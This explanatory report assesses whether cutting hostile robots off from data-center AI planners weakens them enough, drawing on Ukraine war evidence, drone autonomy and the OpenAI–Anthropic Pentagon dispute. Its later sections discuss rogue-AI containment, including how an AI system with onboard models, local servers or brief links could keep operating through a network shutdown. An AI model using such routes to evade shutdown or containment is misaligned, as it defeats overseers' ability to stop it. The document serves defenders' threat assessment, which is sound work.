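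The Russian army lost its live view of much of the fighting when its Starlink access was shut down. Malenko (2026), in *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia’s Newest Battlefield Advantage*, reports that the shutdown reduced drone strikes and deprived command posts and drone crews of some of the live footage they had relied on. Ukrainian units used the lull to evacuate wounded soldiers. The head of Estonia's military intelligence also saw slower coordination and less intense attacks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *How Starlink and Telegram outages hit Russian army* (2026).

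Other attacks continued. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, expected the cutoff to weaken Russian strikes on supply routes far behind the front but not to stop the campaign closer to it, and noted that Russia was already looking for replacements. A Ukrainian source told CEPA that the Russians had become very active with fiber-optic drones, which don't need a satellite. *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* argues that Russia's dispersed infantry assaults largely don't need Starlink either. These assaults did become less frequent, but Ukrainian commanders in one area said the decline lasted only three to four days, according to Ground News' *Starlink Shutdown Hits Russia, Fuels Ukrainian Advances* (2026).

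The only overall estimate, from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, is that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40% less effective, a retained effectiveness of 0.6 to 0.8. But this figure describes a whole army, which could replace drones that no longer worked by switching to cables, artillery or older radios. A single drone that needed live video over Starlink might have retained almost none of its effectiveness.

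According to an AFP analysis relayed by Ground News, Ukraine regained 201 square kilometers in five days that month. The Institute for the Study of War thought the counterattacks had probably exploited Russia's communications problems. The territory regained is a poor measure of the cutoff's effect, because Ukraine chose when to attack and Russia was restricting the messaging app Telegram at about the same time, which made its own coordination harder.

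Forecasts of how long Russia would need to recover from losing Starlink vary widely. Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted* cites a Ukrainian brigade commander who expected Russian forces to find an alternative in about six months. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expects no adequate replacement for three to five years, while Kolomychenko argues that the service can be replaced. All three could be right, because a patchwork of cables, relays and other satellites might restore many operations within months without matching Starlink's coverage for years. How long a disconnection hurts an opponent would therefore depend on which tasks the replacement has to support.

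### Ground robots and their operators

In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* also gives his figure of more than 22,000 ground-robot missions in the first three months of the year, or roughly 245 a day.

That is a lot of use, but it isn't evidence of autonomy, because a robot that a soldier drives from a shelter counts the same as one that finds its own way. The count also covers only completed missions, so it leaves out robots that lost their links and never arrived. According to The Decoder, people remotely controlled the ground robots in a similar attack near Kharkiv in December 2024.

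Bondar wrote in March 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to put autonomous navigation into ground robots. Progress since then appears limited. Drawing partly on interviews with people in the Ukrainian armed forces, Steckler writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026) that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot and often a whole crew.

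Terrain explains part of the difference between air and ground robots. A drone on its final approach usually has open air ahead of it, while a ground robot may have to cross several kilometers of mud, craters and wreckage, any of which can stop it. Steckler notes that even Waymo's cars, which carry far more sensors and drive on mapped streets, sometimes need remote help.

A ground robot without this kind of autonomy loses nearly all its competence when its link fails. It may stop or follow a programmed rule, but its operator can no longer steer it around obstacles such as craters. It is therefore a poor model for a robot with an onboard VLA, which could still control its own movement.

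### How far the comparison reaches

The final approach takes up very little of a mission. *Ukranian Drones* reports that small attack drones can reach about 110 kilometers per hour and that more than 20 minutes often pass between launch and the final approach. One widely used module can take control of the drone two kilometers from the target. At top speed, a drone covers that distance in just over a minute, or about 5% of the flight. From 500 meters, the distance in the September trial, it takes around 16 seconds.

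People do most of the rest, even if software assists them.

| Part of the mission | Who usually does it | If the link fails at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target | Pilot, often with software that highlights objects | The drone may have nothing to attack |
| Decide whether to attack | Pilot or commander | Nobody makes the decision |
| Final approach | Software on the drone | The attack can continue |
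| Check the result and choose what to do next | People, often using another drone's video | Nobody can follow up unless another link works |

The warehouse strike could continue after the link was lost because the pilot had already chosen the building. If the connection had failed before that, the drone would have had no target. The crew learned the result from a second drone that was still connected.

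One company told the New York Times that it had trained drones to search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. People still chose the kind of object to look for in advance. The newspaper knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a combat mission. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer described the current state as "task-level autonomy", meaning abilities such as tracking an object or completing an approach.

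Searching and judging are also harder to move on board. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and models that reason about a scene take far too long to run on a drone. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026), the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said that onboard AI compares camera images with stored examples but does not understand a situation the way an operator does. A high hit rate on a chosen vehicle is therefore almost no evidence that the drone could tell if the vehicle was already wrecked or belonged to its own side.

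The onboard software is also very different from a robot foundation model. Bondar describes small models that companies train on small datasets to run on cheap chips. Steckler adds that US weapons have had similar abilities for decades, and that the main changes are lower cost and larger scale. A drone's ability to steer itself into a truck doesn't show that a humanoid could replan a 30-step task without its data center.

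The effect of losing a link also depends on what it carried. Transformer describes a small model on the drone recognizing targets while everything else happens in the cloud, but at the warehouse a pilot and a navigator did the rest. Sidharth Kaushal, a military analyst in London, told Reuters (*Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine*, 2025) that Starlink antennas on sea drones help operators steer and identify targets. Such a link carries both planning and movement control, so losing it is more like losing a remote policy than losing a planner.

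Wartime experience with remote-controlled ground robots can therefore make disconnected robots look less capable than one with an onboard VLA would be, while experience with drones in their final approach can make them look more capable than they would be on a long task. Neither group includes a robot that normally gets its plans from a data-center model and then has to work without one.

Better use of military records could at least improve the estimates for the final approach. The brigade that flew the warehouse strike already collects large amounts of operational data. A useful record of each attack would show when the link failed, whether the pilot had chosen a target by then, and whether the drone hit it. Including attacks in which the link held would also give the hit rate for connected drones, which the published figures lack.

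## Judging whether disconnection weakens a hostile robot enough to matter

A hostile robot here means one that a person, an army or an AI system directs to hurt people. To judge whether cutting its link is worthwhile, an assessor needs to know how much competence the robot keeps, but also has to decide which harm is at stake and how much weaker the robot must become. For example, a robot that keeps a fifth of its competence without a link might be nearly harmless if it gets one chance to do damage, but very dangerous if it gets fifty.

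### Three tests of "enough"

Disconnection weakens a hostile robot enough if it passes at least one of three tests:

- Prevention: the chance of the harm, over all the attempts the operator can make, falls below a level that the assessor chose beforehand.
- Limited extent: the harm still happens but reaches fewer people, covers a smaller area or ends sooner, by an amount chosen beforehand.
- Time to recover: people can evacuate, make repairs or bring in help before the damage becomes irreversible.

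Suppose hostile robots shut off the power to a hospital whose generators can run for 24 hours. With a data-center planner, the robots could keep repair crews away for 72 hours. Without it, they would lose control of the site after 10 hours. Disconnection would pass the recovery test because the hospital would never go dark, although it wouldn't have prevented the power cut. If the generators lasted only 6 hours, disconnecting the same robots would fail that test. The hospital would be dark for 4 hours instead of 66, which might still count as limiting the extent of the harm.

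All three tests use absolute figures, because a robot that loses a large share of its competence can still be more dangerous than one that loses little. The acceptable level of risk depends on the severity of the harm, so a 1% chance that is tolerable for a broken window may be too high for many deaths. An assessor who picks the level after seeing the results can make almost any robot pass or fail.

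### Four kinds of hostile task

Hostile tasks differ in how much they depend on a planner. The table's verdicts apply to robots with an onboard policy and a remote planner.

| Task | Lost ability that matters most | Likely effect of disconnection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief violence nearby | Choosing a target, if nobody has chosen one yet | Little, once the robot has a target | Strong for specialized weapons, weak for general-purpose robots |
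| Holding a place for days | Noticing changes and recovering from failures | Limits the harm or gives people time, if the job takes judgment | Indirect |
| A campaign that adapts to resistance | Devising new methods | Large, unless people take over the planning | Indirect, with no tests against an opponent |
| Keeping machines charged, repaired and replaced | Diagnosing faults and organizing supplies | Gives people time, over weeks | Almost none |

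#### Brief violence nearby

An attack that lasts seconds or minutes consists mostly of movement, which the onboard policy still controls. Weapons much simpler than a robot foundation model have carried out such attacks for decades. In the interview with Schneider, Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships that can pick out and shoot at incoming missiles once an operator switches it to automatic. Radar-hunting missiles turn on their own sensors partway through flight and destroy the radars they find, with nobody supervising them after launch.

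Together with the hit rates of drones in Ukraine, this is strong evidence that losing a data center doesn't prevent a short attack by a machine built for the purpose. The evidence is much weaker for humanoids, because their policies were trained on tasks like clearing tables and an opponent would fight back. But causing an injury can take less skill than putting a mug in a bin. Factories fence off industrial robots because a heavy arm can hurt someone without any intelligence.

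Disconnection helps more if it comes before the robot has a target, or if the policy itself runs on a server. It may also limit an attack by leaving the robot unable to choose its next target. But if the model that screens out unsafe requests runs remotely, disconnection could make the first attack easier.

#### Holding a place for days

To keep people out of a building for days, robots have to recharge every few hours, notice attempts to get past them and recover when one of them gets stuck. These abilities suffered most in tests of long tasks without a planner. Connected machines haven't mastered them either. Transformer quotes a New York Times report from early 2026 that no autonomous weapon had yet combined endurance with the ability to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target.

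How much disconnection matters depends heavily on how much judgment the robot's job takes. A landmine can keep people out of a field for years with no intelligence or connection. A robot that attacks anything that moves could do much the same until its battery ran out. A robot that has to let some people through, or avoid being fooled by a decoy, needs far more judgment. An assessor should therefore write down what the robots would have to do to hold the place before using a figure from tests of long tasks.

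#### A campaign that adapts to resistance

In a campaign lasting weeks, robots carry out many operations against people who learn from each one. The people might block a route, change their schedule or find an object that confuses the robots' cameras. The robots would then need a new method. GPT-6 Astra's lead over specialized policies on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks suggests that a data-center model would help a lot in finding one. Those were tabletop tasks with no opponent, so the results are better evidence that disconnection would weaken the robots than of how much it would weaken them.

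People can also adapt for the robots. When Russian forces lost Starlink, their drone crews switched to fiber-optic cables and other links. An army could similarly help disconnected robots by having planners write new instructions and soldiers deliver them by hand. A hostile AI system with no human helpers would have a harder time because it couldn't reach its robots.

#### Keeping machines charged, repaired and replaced

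A group of robots that can't maintain itself can do harm only until it breaks down. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) describes an AI system that could threaten human existence as one that might be able to survive and function without human maintainers.

Charging is relatively easy, since even robot vacuum cleaners find their own docks. Repairing a worn gripper means finding the fault, getting the right part and fitting it, which is a long task on equipment the robot may never have handled. Replacing robots requires factories and their supply chains.

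The effect would appear slowly. As an invented example, suppose 2% of a group of 100 robots break down each day, and connected robots could repair half of the broken ones.

| Days | Still working, no repairs | Still working, half repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 | 74 |
| 90 | 16 | 40 |

Disconnection would matter for robots that maintain each other, but a defender who needed relief within a week would hardly notice the effect. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing how well robots maintain each other with and without a data center. If connected robots can't maintain each other either, disconnection makes no difference to this task, and the robots depend on people in both cases.

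### The OpenAI and Anthropic dispute

In February 2026, a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came to include the question of whether a weapon can do without a data-center model. They were negotiating limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, the talks ended on February 27, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The last obstacle was the analysis of bulk data on Americans, but the two sides had also disagreed about weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

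#### OpenAI's case for cloud-only deployment

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons among three uses the company won't allow. As a safeguard, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices, which are computers in the field such as those inside drones. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on such a device.

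Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has some sympathy for this distinction. The policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He thinks an effective weapon of this kind generally won't have a data link, so it can't use a model that works only through the cloud.

Cloud deployment also lets a company keep control of its model. OpenAI can run classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses) and update them when it learns of a problem. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms. A model copied onto thousands of drones would be much harder for a company to monitor or withdraw.

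#### Anthropic's reported case for a gradient

Anthropic reportedly considered a similar arrangement and rejected it. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, citing an unnamed source familiar with the talks, reports that someone proposed keeping the company's models in the cloud and out of the weapons, so that they could analyze intelligence before an operation but not make decisions to kill. Anthropic answered that there is no sharp line between the cloud and the edge (computers on or near the weapons). Drones can reach data centers through mesh networks, in which each machine passes on data for the others. Militaries will want to keep drones connected to the best models, because a better connection makes a drone more capable.

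The Pentagon is also moving computers closer to the fighting through its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, relaying The Atlantic's account, reports that the source said there is little ethical difference between a model making battlefield decisions from a server in Virginia and one making them in the war zone.

Data-center models already do military work without being inside a weapon. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among Claude's uses. Scientific American cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

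Anthropic considered its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but it did not oppose such weapons in principle. It offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable.

#### Two claims that are easy to confuse

An autonomous weapon needs an onboard model if it has to finish its attack after losing its link, but the model can be small. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine that recognize targets with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

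However, jamming and poor coverage are what create the need for an onboard model, and the Pentagon's definition doesn't specify where target selection has to happen. A drone with a working satellite link could send its video to a data center, receive a choice of target and attack with no person involved. Horowitz says that a system without continuous human oversight has no cloud access "by definition", but a link can carry data whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI is therefore right about weapons that must survive jamming, but too confident about those that stay connected.

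The other claim is that a data-center model contributes nothing to what the weapon does. Scout AI's demonstration, in which a large model assigned tasks to drones, is a clear counterexample if that model ran on a server. Horowitz accepts that a cloud model could plan and direct military operations. He worries most about senior commanders trusting its advice too much, which could happen even if the model had no connection to a weapon.

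OpenAI's contract doesn't rule out this kind of contribution. It forbids using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The Decoder reports that Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that the word "direct" allows the models to be part of a weapons system as long as they don't make the final decision. Transformer quotes a source who told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike.

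The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. He runs a competitor that had just lost its own agreement, so his judgment isn't independent. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, which show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That puts pressure on OpenAI's safeguards but doesn't prove that the company weakened them.

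One company's cloud-only rule also can't keep other models out of weapons. The Pentagon later made agreements with eight companies, and TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* points out that Nvidia's Nemotron models are open, so the military can inspect and modify them, and presumably run a small enough one on a drone. Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

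OpenAI's argument assumes that autonomous weapons carry everything they need, in which case cutting them off from a data center after launch accomplishes little. Anthropic reportedly argued that a better connection makes these weapons more capable, which means that cutting it makes them less capable. Anthropic's argument is the best reason to doubt cloud-only deployment as a safeguard, but it is also a reason to expect disconnection to work, provided the link is cut before the data-center model has finished its part.

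### What 50 attempts do to a low success rate

Suppose a hostile robot succeeds at some task 21% of the time when connected and 4% when disconnected. These are roughly the chances of completing 30 steps without retries if each step succeeds 95% or 90% of the time. The robot's retained competence is 4/21, or 0.19, which sounds like a large loss.

Now suppose the operator has 50 such robots, or can send one robot 50 times. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

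$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Attempts | Disconnected (4%) | Connected (21%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 21% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 34% | 91% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 87% | Over 99.9% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 98% | Almost 100% | 0.98 |

If one success is enough to cause the harm, disconnection has hardly reduced the danger from 50 attempts and would fail any sensible test of prevention.

Disconnection still makes the attack more expensive. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the operator needs 13 connected attempts or 74 disconnected ones. That difference could be decisive if the operator owns 20 humanoids and loses one in each attempt. It matters much less for cheap drones. Disconnection may also pass the test of limited extent, because the average number of successes in 50 attempts falls from about 10 to 2.

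### Why identical models fail together

Fifty robots running the same policy can achieve little more than one, because they share the same training and the same gaps in it. People who attack a building, by contrast, have different ideas about how to get in. If the policy can't turn a certain kind of door handle, sending more robots won't help. The policies in *LADDER*, for example, kept failing on the same objects however often they tried.

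Suppose the disconnected robot can handle one type of door in ten and opens that type 40% of the time, so its average success rate is again 4%. If all 50 robots go to the same door, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%, because nine times out of ten none of them can open it. A connected robot, with its planner suggesting other methods, might handle seven types in ten and open those 30% of the time. Its average is still 21%, but the chance that at least one of 50 connected robots gets through is 70%. The ratio of the disconnected group's chance to the connected group's is then 0.14 instead of 0.87.

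An assessor therefore needs to know whether the robots would all try the same door or 50 different ones. If each robot goes to a different building with a randomly chosen type of door, the attempts are independent again and the chance of at least one success returns to 87%. Even then, a shared weakness such as poor vision in heavy rain could stop all the robots on the same day.

Shared training also makes a first success more alarming. Before any robot has tried the door, a disconnected robot has a 4% chance of opening it. After one robot gets through, the defenders know that the policy can handle this type of door, so the next attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding. They should change the lock rather than treat the first success as luck.

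### When one success isn't enough

Some harms need many successes. Suppose the operator of those 50 robots needs at least ten to succeed, perhaps to block ten roads at once. If the attempts are independent, the connected group manages this 62% of the time, and the disconnected group about once in 40,000 tries. Disconnection now easily passes the prevention test, although each robot's success rates haven't changed.

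The effect is similar when a robot must keep succeeding. Suppose a robot guarding a doorway gets through each hour without a lapse 99% of the time when connected and 96% when disconnected, and one lapse lets people in. Over 50 hours,

$$0.99^{50} = 61\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.96^{50} = 13\%$$

Repetition favors the side that needs to succeed only once, so a 4% success rate was enough for an attacker who needed one success in 50 attempts. When robots hold a place, repetition favors the people trying to get past them, because a 4% failure rate is too high for a guard that must go 50 hours without a lapse.

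The guard does better than this if its lapses cluster, just as a robot does better on a long task if its errors cluster. So shared or repeated causes of failure help a guard that must avoid every lapse, but hurt an attacker that needs only one success.

### What could overturn a verdict

#### Plans loaded beforehand

If the planner finished its work before the link failed, the robot may lose little at first, as the lists of steps in *LADDER* showed. A plan for a brief attack could easily last to the end, but a plan for a campaign becomes outdated as people respond to it. If each day brings a 20% chance of something the plan doesn't cover, the plan has only a 21% chance of still being good after a week. Anyone judging the robot should therefore specify how much the planner could have sent before the cut, and assume that an operator who expects to be cut off has prepared for it.

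#### A local server

Cutting a building's internet connection doesn't stop robots from using a server in its basement. Defenders would also have to stop the server, cut its power or block the local radio link. A judgment that assumes such robots are completely isolated could be badly wrong. Military programs that move computing closer to the fighting will make local servers like this more common.

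#### A brief or partial cut

A robot needs very little connection time to use a remote planner. Suppose it has a link for only one minute in every hour and is cut off the other 98% of the time. Over a slow link of one megabit per second, it can send a 200-kilobyte image in 1.6 seconds. If the planner takes 7.7 seconds per decision and replies with a short text, the whole exchange takes about ten seconds. The robot could therefore get a new plan for the next hour each time it connects.

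A robot whose policy runs remotely would be almost useless over the same link. Blocking 98% of the connection may therefore stop one robot but barely slow another. Brief disconnections also do little against long tasks that the operator can postpone, as Ukrainian units postponed some missions during the Starlink outage.

#### Better small models

Judgments that a disconnected robot can't cause a particular harm will last longest when connected robots can't cause it either. If a data-center model can already do the planning, a model small enough to run on the robot may soon do it too. Epoch AI estimates that such models trail by 6 to 12 months, so an ability that first appeared in a data center in January 2026 could reach a robot's onboard computer between July 2026 and January 2027. These dates are a reason to test again, not a forecast, because the robot's processor might still be too slow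 and some abilities may take longer to reach small models.

Improvements in data-center models can also make retained competence misleading. If a new planner raises the connected robot's success rate from 21% to 42% and the disconnected rate stays at 4%, retained competence falls from 0.19 to 0.095, even though the disconnected robot is as dangerous as before.

#### The cost of a wide shutdown

Even when disconnection would work, it may hurt defenders more than it helps them. Blocking one building's connection inconveniences the people inside, but for an AI system spread across computers worldwide, Vermeer considers shutting down the internet. This would disrupt banking, industrial controls, public safety, traffic control and military operations, many of which defenders would need in such a crisis. It might also fail, because the network has many redundant routes, including private cables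 and satellites, and a capable AI system might find its own way through. If it worked, it would contain the system without removing it, and people would have to organize the removal without the internet. Vermeer writes that a more drastic option, nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, would have to hurt the AI system more than it hurts people's ability to respond. The same condition applies to a shutdown, and robots with good onboard models would make that condition hard to meet, since they could keep working while defenders lost communications. Where authorities can identify the computers involved, cutting power to a particular data center would do much less damage.

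### What a credible assessment must report

A reader should be able to check the verdict and see what would change it. A credible assessment therefore reports:

1. the harm, the test of "enough" and the acceptable level, with evidence that the assessor chose the level before seeing the results;
2. the robot's hardware and the version of every model on it, both as shipped and in the best configuration a hostile operator could install;
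3. which links failed, when and for how long, and whether the robot could still reach a local server, other robots or a human planner;
4. what plans, maps and target descriptions the robot already held;
5. success rates with and without the link, the number of attempts, confidence intervals and the time taken;
6. how many attempts the operator could make, how many successes the harm requires and whether the attempts would tend to fail together;
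7. where each figure came from, such as a test of this robot, a simulation, a different machine or an assumption;
8. what the cut would cost the defenders;
9. who paid for the assessment and who ran the tests;
10. the expiry date, and the events that would end the verdict sooner.

Suppose a team tests whether a humanoid can keep volunteers out of a pump's control room for an hour by standing in their way. The robot succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts when connected and in 15 of 50 with every outside link cut, so its retained competence is 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.51. The team had decided that disconnection would count as prevention only if the robot's success rate was at most 5%. The disconnected rate is 30%, with an interval of 19% to 44%, so disconnection clearly fails that test.

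The pump can stand idle for 30 minutes without damage, so the recovery test depends on how quickly the volunteers got in. If they got in within 20 minutes in all 35 other attempts, disconnection saved the pump in 70% of attempts, compared with at most 10% when the robot was connected. The ratio of 0.33 alone does not show this difference.

The team might treat its verdict as valid for three months, but it should expire immediately if someone installs a new onboard planner, adds a local server or gives the robot a faster computer. Once it expires, the old figures can help in designing the next test, but nobody should rely on them to decide whether cutting the link will keep people safe.
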